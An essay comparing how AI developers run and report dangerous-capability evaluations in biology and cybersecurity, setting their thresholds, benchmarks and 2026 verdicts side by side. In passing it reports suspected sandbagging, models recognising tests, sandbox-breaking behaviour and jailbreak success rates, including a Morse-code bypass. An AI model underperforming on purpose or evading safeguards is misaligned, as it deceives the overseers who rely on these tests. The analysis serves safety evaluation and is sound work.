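# Comparing AI developers' dangerous-capability evaluations: why their standards differ and what follows for judging safety

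## What dangerous-capability evaluations measure, and what comparing developers requires

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers run these tests before releasing a model, publish some of the results, and cite them when explaining why they consider the release acceptable. They most often test whether a model can help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, or automate AI research at the level of human experts, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that also tests models.

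Dangerous-capability evaluations measure what a model can do, not what it tends to do. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) distinguishes the two as capability and propensity. A model that could break into a bank's network but never tries has the capability without the propensity.

### Terms and documents

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model has them. OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. Its core is capability thresholds, the levels of a dangerous capability at which the company has to respond. In biology and chemistry, for example, a model reaches the High threshold when it can give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires adequate safeguards before a High model is deployed.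 A Critical model, one that could open new pathways to severe harm, needs them during development as well. A verdict is the developer's stated conclusion on whether a model has reached a threshold. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI judged its model GPT-6 Astra to be Critical in cybersecurity, the first of its models at that level.

Developers usually publish their verdicts in a system card, the report that accompanies a model (some call it a model card or model report). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers tests in biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, threat modelling (working out how a model's help could lead to actual harm), and safeguards. The amount of detail varies a good deal, and NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* found that developers can give little information on how they reached their results.

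Elicitation means trying to get a model's best performance in a test, through prompts, tools, extra attempts, computing time or further training. In its August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI said it measures capabilities at the model's maximum reasoning effort to get an upper bound. It said it runs safety evaluations, such as those on disallowed content, at the lowest setting it deploys, because most usage happens there. Both choices are sensible, but two results in the same document can therefore come from the same model at very different levels of reasoning effort.

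Safeguards are measures that stop a deployed model from giving dangerous help. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has classifiers, filters that screen requests, which block exploit generation and most biology research tasks. An older Claude model answers the blocked requests instead. Safeguards also make capabilities harder to measure, because a model that declines a question scores nothing on it even if it knows the answer. One remedy is to test a helpful-only model, a version without refusal training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes using a helpful-only variant "with reduced safety training" to test how well the model can plan and run a simulated covert influence operation. Reduced safety training may not mean none, so comparing developers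 requires checking what each one means by "helpful-only".

Dangerous-capability evaluation is a new practice. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting these tests, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) trace the format of today's reports to the model cards that Mitchell and colleagues described in 2019. The first safety framework appeared in September 2023, according to METR, and OpenAI published its own that December. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such policies, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one. Legal duties followed from 2025 under California's Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers to publish a framework, and the EU's AI Act with its Code of Practice. The frameworks are still changing. OpenAI was rewriting its own in August 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI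 To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from the same month, lists updated thresholds for AI research and for novel weapons among its contents.

### Kinds of test

The simplest test is a question set, a fixed list of items with scored answers. For one called Bio-Probe, OpenAI collected 21 experimental results from seven academics (quoted in Turner, 2026, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*). The model reads about an experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis. It cannot have memorised the answers because the academics had not yet made the results public. Question sets are easy to repeat on the next model, but they show little about whether a model can complete a long task, and small changes turn one into a different test. McCaslin and colleagues note that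 OpenAI once converted ProtocolQA, a published biology set, from multiple choice to open-ended questions to make it harder and more realistic. Scores on that version are not comparable with scores on the original.

Agent tasks test whether a model can do the work itself. The model works inside a harness, software that gives it tools, memory and instructions, and is scored on the results of its actions. OpenAI tested GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, on flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine that had become public between June and August 2026. The model managed to run code of its choosing in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026).

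In expert red-teaming, specialists work with the model or attack it and follow up whatever looks promising, so the result depends on their skill and the graders' judgement. Anthropic ran an exercise close to this for Mythos 5.2, in which expert teams worked on scenarios involving bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and rare earths. Mowshowitz quotes the findings in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, one of his system card reviews. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model repeatedly overrated the novelty of small variations on existing work.

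Those 15 days are an estimate. An uplift study would measure the difference by comparing how well people do a task with the model to how well they do it with ordinary tools such as internet search, often with participants randomly assigned to each group. Anthropic ran such a controlled trial on bioweapons acquisition and planning for Claude 4. An uplift study measures how much help a novice gets, which is the concern of a threshold like OpenAI's High level, more directly than any quiz can. But it takes time and human participants, and its result depends on who they were and how well they used the model.

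### From a test score to the risk that remains

To judge safety from an evaluation score, a developer estimates what the model can do, decides whether that estimate meets a threshold, and then assesses how much risk remains once safeguards are in place. Developers can differ at each step.

The 53.5% result describes one model in one harness on a particular set of browser flaws that were already public. Treating it as an estimate of general hacking ability means assuming that the tasks resemble real attacks and that the testers came close to the model's best performance. Low scores are harder to interpret. As McCaslin and colleagues point out, readers of a system card often cannot tell whether a poor result reflects a weak model, weak elicitation or safeguards that were active during the test. The model may also recognise that it is being tested, and GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this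 than its predecessor. When its scores on one group of biological tests fell slightly, Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, worried about sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, though he had no proof of it. Success on a realistic task is therefore good evidence of ability, and much stronger than the evidence failure gives of inability. The Singapore Consensus holds that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability. Developers also differ in whether they promise to draw out a model's full capabilities. Seven of the twelve policies METR compared included that commitment.

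The verdict a developer draws from a capability result depends on how it words its threshold and how it treats mixed evidence. Irregular, an outside security firm, found that GPT-6.2 Astra could discover and exploit unknown flaws in widely used systems, one of which let a malicious app read private data on a popular mobile operating system. But no model succeeded against a fully protected target, and the 15 hardest challenges went unsolved. OpenAI rated the model Critical, but a company with a stricter reading of "well-protected" could have withheld that rating based on the same results.

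Anthropic relies more on comparison with its own earlier models. Under its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a model reaches CB-1 if it can meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it can replace the rare expert talent that novel weapons require. Anthropic placed Opus 5.5 at CB-1 partly because the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's CB-2 decision on the later Mythos 5.2, but he calls such assessments "a function of vibes" and complains that nobody outside the company knows what score would have changed the decision.

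Companies also differ in where they put the burden of proof, and one company can shift it from one month to the next. In August 2026 OpenAI announced only that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra and paused work that did not meet stricter security rules, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes. OpenAI did not give a firm verdict until 1 September.

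The risk that remains after a capability evaluation depends on the model's safeguards, who has access to it, and how well the developer protects its weights, the files that a thief could run without any filter. After judging GPT-6.2 Astra Critical, OpenAI tightened its default restrictions so far that, by its own account, the model is less useful for permitted cybersecurity work than the weaker GPT-6 Astra. All twelve policies in METR's survey include some protective measures at deployment, but only nine set conditions for halting a deployment. An argument that the remaining risk is low can also depend on many claims. Anthropic's Risk Report divides its case on misaligned models, those that might act against their developer's intentions, into eight main claims with evidence for each, and a reader who rejects one of them may reject the conclusion.

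### What "which is safer?" can mean

Someone who asks which of two companies has the safer model may want to know which model could do more harm if nothing restrained it, which is riskier in the form people can use, or which company tests more carefully. The answers can point to different companies, and no single kind of evidence can answer all three questions.

The harm a model could do without safeguards matters if someone steals its weights or gets past its filters, or if the developer releases the weights publicly. To compare two models' capacity for such harm, a tester needs to give both the same tasks, score them the same way, remove refusals, and try equally hard to elicit their capabilities. Anthropic can do that with its own models. On 1,829 previously published software vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6%, and Opus 5.5 with its safeguards disabled rediscovered 81.3%.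 OpenAI's browser test can't be used to place GPT-6.2 Astra on that scale. The developers' verdicts don't help much either, because "Critical" and "CB-1" come from different frameworks and, in this case, concern different dangers.

A model's risk as deployed also depends on its safeguards and who can use it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model in two forms. Fable is for general use, while Mythos has looser safeguards and is for vetted people and organisations. Without safeguards, the two are equally dangerous. Which one adds more risk in use depends on whether the vetting works as well as the filters do. Assessing that risk requires testing attacks on the product as sold, together with information about access. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by a testing company, supplies some of this evidence for 54 models. It puts the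 chance that one attempt at a jailbreak (a prompt designed to defeat safeguards) extracts help with chemical weapons at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon.

The ranking is clear on this one measure, but attackers can try more than once. If each attempt succeeded independently at those rates, fifty attempts would succeed at least once about 51% of the time against the OpenAI model and 95% against Google's. Real attempts are not independent, and a company may ban the account long before the fiftieth. The rates also don't measure how useful the extracted help would be, which depends on the model's capability. Some failures are discovered only after release. For example, the Singapore Consensus cites a system that gave bomb-making instructions when asked in Morse code.

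A tester with enough access can study capability and safeguards together. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by a nonprofit that works on biological risk, covers variants of one model with full production safeguards, with the outer filters off, and with no biological safeguards at all. An early variant with only the outer filters off rarely refused requests for help evading screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every one. The production versions had refused throughout, so testing only the product would have missed the early variant's weakness.

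A model's scores don't show how carefully the company tested it. To judge that, readers need to know which version the testers used, which safeguards were on, how many runs they made, how well people did on the same test, and what result would have changed the verdict. McCaslin and colleagues turn these points into a checklist, but they say it grades the reporting and not the quality of the tests, so a well-documented test can still be weak. The time outside testers get is also evidence of how careful the testing was. NPR reports that SecureBio had agreed on five business days with OpenAI's Astra before its public release but got four. A voluntary standard for evaluators suggests that at least 20 are often necessary.

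Careful testing can make a developer look worse, because more thorough elicitation tends to find more capability. In November 2026 OpenAI judged that GPT-6.2 Astra meets its High threshold for AI self-improvement, while Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its own, separately worded threshold for AI research. Judged by these verdicts alone, OpenAI's model would look more dangerous. Mowshowitz credited OpenAI for admitting the result "rather than dodging" and disputed Anthropic's decision, citing a METR estimate that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9. That estimate does not prove Anthropic wrong, because it concerned a different internal model, though Mowshowitz considers the two reasonably close in capability.

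## Comparing the danger thresholds before the test results

Each developer judges its models against danger thresholds it set itself, so a comparison of two developers' verdicts should start with whether their thresholds are the same. If they aren't, studying the test scores more closely won't make the verdicts comparable.

METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks it surveyed; Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA had published frameworks without them. The law now pushes companies to set thresholds. Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to describe the thresholds they use, and the EU's Code of Practice asks its signatories for measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. Both let each company decide where to set its thresholds.

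The frameworks also cover different dangers. Meta's covers cybersecurity, along with chemical and biological risks. Google DeepMind's adds harmful manipulation, AI research and misalignment. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company handles persuasion outside its framework and was still developing threat models for nuclear and radiological risks. Google DeepMind groups chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons together, so its CBRN verdict covers more than OpenAI's verdict on biology and chemistry.

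### Four questions about a biology threshold

Two frameworks that name the same danger can still differ in who they assume the attacker is, what help counts, what the developer compares that help with, and whether the rating takes safeguards into account. The table below compares the frameworks on these points for biology. Anthropic's rows follow its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. The policy uses the terms "non-novel" and "novel" weapons, and the system cards call the two levels CB-1 and CB-2. The other rows follow the frameworks as METR quoted them in December 2025. Meta's row also draws on Meta's rating of its model Muse Spark, as summarised in 2026 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety.

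| Threshold | Assumed attacker | Help that counts | Compared with | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic CB-1 | Individuals or groups "with basic technical backgrounds" | Significant help to make or obtain, and deploy, weapons with catastrophic potential | Not stated | Left out |
| Anthropic CB-2 | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | Replacing a world-leading specialist in developing a novel weapon | The best AI models of 2023 | Left out |
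| OpenAI High | A "novice" with a basic relevant technical background | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat | Tools available in 2021 | Left out |
| OpenAI Critical | An expert, or no person at all | Enabling a highly dangerous novel threat, or carrying out the whole engineering cycle alone | Not stated | Left out |
| Google DeepMind CBRN uplift level 1 | "Low to medium resourced actors" | Uplift that adds expected harm "at severe scale" | A world without generative AI | Left out |
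| Meta high risk | Varies by scenario, from unskilled cells to well-resourced experts | A substantial contribution to a threat scenario | What the model "uniquely" enables | Rated before and after |
| xAI benchmark limits | Depends on the benchmark | A score on the benchmark | A numerical limit | Depends on the benchmark |

OpenAI and Anthropic assume nearly the same attacker in their High and CB-1 thresholds. Google DeepMind instead describes attackers by their resources. A trained virologist working alone with little money would count as low-resourced for Google DeepMind, but would not be the novice in OpenAI's threshold. Meta uses scenarios. In one, a small cell of people with low or moderate skill carries out complex laboratory protocols. In others, well-resourced experts scale up production of a high-impact agent, or a group with extensive resources speeds up work on a novel one. Meta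 rates a model by how much it helps with any of these, so readers can't tell from a "high" rating whether the model helps beginners or experts.

Microsoft and OpenAI both have levels named High and Critical, but they define them differently. Microsoft rates a model High if it gives meaningful uplift to someone with, for example, a science education who wants to make a known weapon, and Critical if it significantly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled person. OpenAI's High level covers anyone with a basic relevant background. The same model could therefore be High at OpenAI and Critical at Microsoft, depending on how each company reads "basic" and "low-skilled".

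The kind of help matters as much as the attacker. CB-1 concerns both making or obtaining a weapon and deploying it, and the weapon must have "serious potential for catastrophic damages". OpenAI's High covers only creating a known threat and sets no minimum size. On the wording alone, a model that helped a novice make enough of a known poison to kill a few people could meet OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's. Google DeepMind's level depends on expected harm, which is the damage an attack would do multiplied by its probability. A model that raised the chance of an attack killing 100,000 people by one percentage point would add 1,000 expected deaths. So would a model that raised the chance of an attack killing 1,000 people from zero to 100%. Neither OpenAI's High nor CB-1 requires this calculation.

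The upper levels match even less well. To reach CB-2, a model has to be able to replace one of perhaps a few hundred specialists through the whole process, from designing an agent to spreading it, and the weapon's consequences have to be at least comparable to those of COVID-19. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level either by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat or by completing the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a "regulated or novel biological threat" without human intervention. The second criterion includes regulated agents that already exist, so a model that could make one in an automated laboratory would be Critical at OpenAI. It would not reach CB-2 on that ground, because CB-2 concerns only novel weapons. The two companies could therefore publish opposite verdicts on such a model even if they agreed about what it can do.

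### Baselines and safeguards

A threshold for "help" requires a baseline, and the developers chose different ones. OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Google DeepMind's baseline, a world without generative AI, is nearly the same. Anthropic's baseline for CB-2 is what a team could do with the best models of 2023, so help that those models could already give does not count.

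There is a good argument for keeping the baseline fixed in the past. If developers compared each new model with whatever was already on the market, every release would look like a small step, and the total risk could grow a great deal without any model crossing a threshold. But an old baseline becomes less useful for judging the newest models, because nearly all of them will eventually exceed it. Meta instead bases its thresholds on how far a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. On a strict reading, a model adds little if a rival's free model already gives the same help, so its rating would depend on what other companies had released.

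Most of these thresholds describe the model without its safeguards. Google DeepMind defines its Critical Capability Levels as levels at which a model may pose heightened risk "absent mitigation measures". At Anthropic and OpenAI, a model that reaches a level needs safeguards, and adding them doesn't lower its level. Meta publishes one rating for the model with safeguards and another for the model without them. Microsoft's lowest level is unusual because a model can qualify for it by not responding to questions about CBRN attacks.

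A system card's overall conclusion may include safeguards even when the thresholds do not. Anthropic (2026) concluded that catastrophic risks from deploying Claude Opus 4.8 remained low "given our current mitigations". That judgement covers the model and its safeguards together, so comparing it with OpenAI's High would be a mistake, because High describes the model alone.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes a test that shows how much this matters. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5.5 five attempts at each of ten challenges in planning and carrying out multistage cyber operations, and repeated the test with safeguards configured for three types of user. For users without special approval, the safeguards stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With the settings for approved defenders, they stopped 46 attempts at some point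 and four succeeded (8%). With the settings for approved red teams, who simulate attacks professionally, they stopped none and the model completed 34 (68%).

### When the wording changes under the same name

A label's meaning can also change from month to month. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. The older policy quoted in METR's survey had an upper weapons level, CBRN-4, for substantial uplift to "moderately resourced state programs", and it covered nuclear and radiological weapons. By April the policy covered only chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) set the novel-weapons threshold at significant help to threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, for weapons that could do damage "far beyond those of past catastrophes such as COVID-19".

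Anthropic replaced that wording on 26 May, explaining only that the revision would "better track the threat model of concern" (Anthropic, 2026). The revision lowered the damage required from far beyond that of COVID-19 to comparable with it, which made that part of the threshold easier to meet. It also raised the help required from significant assistance to replacing a scarce specialist, which made that part harder to meet.

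In the *Claude Fable 5* system card, published in June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and added that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". The April threshold already covered significant help to capable teams, so under that wording the verdict would have depended on how much damage the resulting weapons could do. Under the new wording, Anthropic could accept that the model helps such teams considerably and still conclude that it doesn't replace their specialists.

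Paraphrases make the thresholds harder to compare. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, describes the evaluation as focused on whether models can "substitute for or meaningfully accelerate expert researchers". The policy's threshold mentions only substitution, which is a higher bar than acceleration. Someone comparing developers should use the policy text in force on the date of the system card.

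The gap between two levels can also be very wide. Anthropic gave the same verdict, CB-1 but not CB-2, to Mythos 5, to Claude Opus 5 (in its July system card) and to Opus 5.5 in September. That range runs from helping a science graduate make a known weapon to falling just short of a world-leading specialist. So two models judged by one company under the same wording can share a verdict and still differ a good deal in what they can do.

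### Five biology verdicts from mid-2026

In mid-2026, the Future of Life Institute listed the biology verdicts on nine developers' flagship models. Five of those verdicts show what happens when someone tries to turn them into a ranking.

- **Claude Opus 4.7:** Anthropic found it hard to be confident whether the model had reached CB-1, and judged that it had not reached CB-2.
- **GPT-5.5:** OpenAI treated the model as High and below Critical.
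- **Gemini 3.1 Pro:** Google DeepMind placed the model below its first CBRN level, and also below the alert threshold, a lower mark that gives warning before a model reaches the level itself.
- **Muse Spark:** Meta rated the model high risk without safeguards and "moderate or lower" with them.
- **Grok 4.1:** xAI reported test results and assigned no level.

The developers' thresholds differ, so their labels don't support any part of the danger ranking they suggest. Going by the labels alone, GPT-5.5 and Muse Spark look the most dangerous, with Opus 4.7 just behind, Gemini 3.1 Pro lower, and Grok 4.1 either last or missing.

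GPT-5.5 and Muse Spark were both rated High before safeguards, but the two companies define the rating differently. OpenAI's High refers to a novice making a known threat. Meta's means that the company could not rule out that the model would contribute substantially to one or more of its scenarios, some of which involve experts. Meta also re-rates a model after adding safeguards, and OpenAI does not. Muse Spark as released is therefore rated "moderate or lower" while GPT-5.5 remains High, and a table of the released models would put them at different levels for that reason alone.

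GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 may differ mostly in how their developers express doubt. Anthropic's expert testers found that Opus 4.7 was good at drawing together published research but weak where a task needed new approaches, and that it needed heavy guidance through catastrophic scenarios. Anthropic still concluded that the model required protections at least as strong as ASL-3, its set of safeguards for models at CB-1. Both companies therefore chose to protect their models as if they could help someone with basic training, although OpenAI classified its model as High while Anthropic recorded uncertainty about whether its model had reached CB-1. The wording of CB-1 is also more demanding, since it includes deployment and catastrophic potential, so the same model could clearly meet the High threshold and only doubtfully meet CB-1.

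Gemini 3.1 Pro's result, "below the alert threshold", is the easiest to mistake for a clean one. Google DeepMind found that the model can provide highly accurate and actionable information, but that this information is not novel, complete or detailed enough at critical stages to significantly help low- to medium-resourced attackers. Under OpenAI's wording, such information might well count as "meaningful" help compared with the tools of 2021. That wording would allow OpenAI to rate a model with these results High, though whether it would have done so is an open question.

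Grok 4.1's missing level is not evidence of low risk. Its biology results were broadly similar to those of Grok 4. METR notes that xAI relies heavily on quantitative benchmarks, unlike most developers, and xAI describes its thresholds as ones it "may utilize". The advantage of a numerical limit is that outsiders can see whether a model exceeds it, but the limit means little until someone explains which attackers could do what with a model at that score. The institute found no mention of any biological risk evaluations for DeepSeek V4, Qwen 3.5 Max or Mistral Large 3.

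As worded, all five verdicts could be true of a single model. It might give a novice meaningful help compared with what was available in 2021, leave Anthropic unsure whether it could help with catastrophic weapons, add no severe harm in Google DeepMind's scenarios, and concern Meta until the filters were applied. xAI could test the same model and publish only its scores. The real models may differ, perhaps by a lot, but a reader would need common tests to find out.

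### Cybersecurity, where one side has no threshold

The mismatch is simpler in cybersecurity. Anthropic's current Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) has thresholds only for non-novel weapons, novel weapons, misaligned systems and automated research, not for cyberattacks. The Future of Life Institute therefore recorded "RSP Decisions not applicable" for Opus 4.7, while OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High but below Critical in cybersecurity.

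OpenAI's cyber thresholds are based on how capable a model is of carrying out attacks. A model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to cyberattacks, according to the text quoted in AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. GPT-5.5 fell short of Critical because it could not independently produce working full-chain exploits, which combine several flaws into a complete attack, against hardened real-world targets. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited "preliminary evidence" that GPT-6 Astra might meet the Critical threshold, and on 1 September the company concluded that it did.

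Three weeks later, Anthropic published its system card for Opus 5.5. The card reported that the model matched or exceeded Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 on every cyber evaluation it included, and that Anthropic saw no sign that the model could develop novel offensive capabilities. It did not assign these results a level. A chart of cyber verdicts for September 2026 would therefore have "Critical" beside Astra and an empty cell beside Opus 5.5, because of how Anthropic organised its policy. The empty cell would not prove that Anthropic has no cyber threshold, since the company deals with legal requirements such as Senate Bill 53's in separate documents, including the Frontier Compliance Framework, which the card mentions.

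Anthropic's actions suggest that it takes the danger seriously even without a formal level. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic reserves its least restricted cyber access for a small group of verified organisations and reviews each applicant with the US government. By Anthropic's count, partners using its Mythos models found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their own systems between April and July 2026.

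## Matching the tests, and why developers choose different ones

After comparing two developers' thresholds, a reader should check whether the developers ran the same tests, which they mostly didn't. In biology, several developers use versions of SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), but most other tests are private or used by only one company. In cybersecurity, developers share only a few tests, and those changed during 2026.

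The table lists the tests developers reported for their own models and leaves out most work by outside testers. The Mythos 5.1 row draws on Anthropic's system card, and the Astra row on OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), both from September. The other rows draw on the grading sheets that the Future of Life Institute published in July. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the institute took some details from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which covers the previous model. A capture-the-flag challenge is a hacking exercise in which the solver breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text.

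| Developer and model | Biology and chemistry | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Opus 4.7 | Expert red-teaming; long virology tasks; VCT with images; evading DNA-order screening; modelling and designing biological sequences | Cybench (35 capture-the-flag challenges); CyberGym (1,507 tasks); Firefox 147 exploits |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 | Human-run tests; automated tests for known weapons; RNA modelling and design; AAV capsid prediction | ExploitBench; ExploitGym; OSS-Fuzz; Firefox 147 exploits |
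| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | VCT with images (350 questions); ProtocolQA, open-ended; tacit-knowledge questions; TroubleshootingBench; protein binding; DNA design | In-house capture-the-flag; CVE-Bench; 15 simulated networks; VulnLMP (open-ended attacks on real software) |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | VCT with images (322 questions); ProtocolQA, open-ended; tacit-knowledge questions; TroubleshootingBench; AAV capsid prediction; three new tests on unpublished data | ExploitBench and an in-house update of it; ExploitGym; SEC-bench Pro; SRE-Bench; Sandbox Bench; expert-supervised attacks |
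| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | VCT; LAB-Bench; open-ended questions; red-teaming by attack stage; an outside laboratory trial | "Key skills" set, versions 1 and 2 |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Scientific knowledge; laboratory debugging; agent tasks in science | Knowledge tests; capture-the-flag; realistic challenges; social engineering |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | WMDP and VCT, text only; protocol troubleshooting; cloning; chemistry questions | WMDP Cyber; Cybench |
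| Z.ai, GLM-5 | No details | CyberGym, as a general performance score |
| DeepSeek V4; Alibaba, Qwen 3.5 Max; Mistral Large 3 | None | None |

### Shared tests and lookalikes

Each VCT question describes a problem in a virology laboratory, sometimes with an image. In OpenAI's version, the model reads four to ten statements and gets credit only if it selects all the true ones and none of the false ones. The 36 virologists SecureBio recruited averaged 22.1%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 55.78%. Anthropic also uses a version with images, so VCT is the closest match between the two companies' biology tests.

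Other developers' versions match less closely. xAI gives its models only the text questions. In 2025 Google DeepMind gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a version in which each question had a single correct choice, according to an earlier edition of the Future of Life Institute's sheets. SecureBio has since produced a second edition, VCT-v2. A column headed "VCT" could therefore mix several tests, so whoever fills it in should record the version and number of questions beside each score.

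Developers have also used different parts of LAB-Bench, a public set of biology questions from the research organisation FutureHouse. Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro included the cloning scenarios. OpenAI uses 108 questions from another part, ProtocolQA, in the open-ended form described earlier. Anthropic used a subset for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, but the institute doesn't list LAB-Bench for Opus 4.7. All three companies can say they have used LAB-Bench, but no two of these scores are comparable.

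Anthropic and OpenAI both reported a test called AAV capsid packaging prediction in September. AAV is a virus that gene therapies use to carry DNA into cells, and the capsid is its protein shell. In OpenAI's version, which Dyno Therapeutics developed, the model receives 5,000 shell sequences labelled with how well each one packaged DNA, then predicts the results for 1,100 others. The score is a rank correlation, which would be 1 if the model ranked them all correctly. A simple baseline scores 0.288, Astra scored 0.528, and OpenAI's provisional danger mark is 0.600. Anthropic's result is comparable with Astra's only if both companies used the same sequences and gave the model the same number of labelled examples, because extra examples make the prediction easier.

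The overlap in cybersecurity tests depends on when the comparison is made. Anthropic and OpenAI used none of the same in-house cyber tests for Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Anthropic shared one test, Cybench, with xAI, but ran a subset of 35 challenges. By September, Anthropic no longer listed Cybench and shared ExploitBench and ExploitGym with OpenAI.

ExploitBench and ExploitGym have similar names but score models differently. ExploitBench contains 41 known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. A model can earn up to 16 marks per flaw, for stages ranging from reaching the faulty code to running code of its own choosing. ExploitGym has 869 challenges, covering ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel, with no marks for partial progress. A model could therefore score 60% on ExploitBench without ever completing an attack, but would have to complete most of the challenges to score 60% on ExploitGym. ExploitGym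 is now the better basis for comparison, because Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried, so that test can't show whether another model is stronger.

Scores on a public test can also stop being comparable when a developer improves the test. OpenAI found that the public grader for SEC-bench Pro, a set of 183 flaws in browser engines, did not reliably detect whether a model had triggered the intended flaw. OpenAI added an AI agent to investigate this and reported the improvement to the test's maintainer. Its scores are probably more accurate, but they shouldn't be compared directly with scores from the original grader.

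Other tests share only a general description. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on 15 simulated networks, while the second version of Google DeepMind's "key skills" set simulates complete multistage attacks. Each company built its own tasks, and nobody outside the companies can say which are harder, though both sets seem to test whether a model can carry out an attack from start to finish. The first version of the Google set has 50 challenges in four areas: reconnaissance, building tools, using them, and operational security, which includes avoiding detection. A model could be excellent at the exploits in ExploitGym and still be poor at staying hidden, so a high score on one set doesn't predict a high score on the other.

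Several tests have no counterpart at other companies. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced three biology tests that use unpublished laboratory results. In one, the model predicts how well three previously uncharacterised bat coronaviruses enter cells, using measurements that cover 35 versions of the mammalian protein the virus attaches to. In another, it predicts which mutations will appear as bacteria-infecting viruses and their hosts' DNA evolve together over 30 days. The third concerns mutations in a human protein. Google DeepMind has preliminary results from a laboratory uplift study run by Panoplia Laboratories. These tests may be among the most informative in the table, but readers can't use them to rank one company's model against another's.

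### Gaps in coverage

A verdict's label can be broader than the testing behind it. OpenAI puts biological and chemical weapons in one category but prioritises biology, where it considers the potential harm greater. It uses the biology results as indicators for both. All ten tests in its overview for Astra are biological. Anthropic's red team for Opus 4.7 included nine biology experts and two chemistry experts. Google DeepMind writes its open-ended questions for all the CBRN domains.

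A test may also cover only one of the forms in which people use the model. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (April 2026) covers CBRN, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation. Users can run Grok 4.20 as a single agent or as several agents working together, but xAI tested the single-agent form unless it states otherwise. Readers can't assume the same results hold for the multi-agent form.

Four of the nine developers on the institute's July sheets had published no dangerous-capability results for their flagship models. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral had published none for biology, as already noted, or for cybersecurity or any other danger the institute checked. The institute recorded that Z.ai had released the version of GLM-5 it had evaluated, but found no details of the evaluations.

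Z.ai published a score of 43.2% on CyberGym, a public test of finding vulnerabilities in open-source software. It presented the result as a measure of general performance, while Anthropic ran the same benchmark on Opus 4.7 as part of its cyber evaluation. Finding matching tests can therefore require searching the sections where developers advertise their models' abilities, as well as their safety evaluations.

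A company that publishes no results may still have run tests. Three of the four companies are Chinese, and the institute found that no binding national rule in China explicitly addresses frontier AI risks or defines how to assess them. That may help explain why those three published nothing, but it doesn't explain why Mistral, which is French, didn't publish either. Practices can also change quickly. In 2025, Meta described its tests of Llama 4 only in general terms, without methods, but it then published detailed results for Muse Spark.

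### Scientific and security reasons

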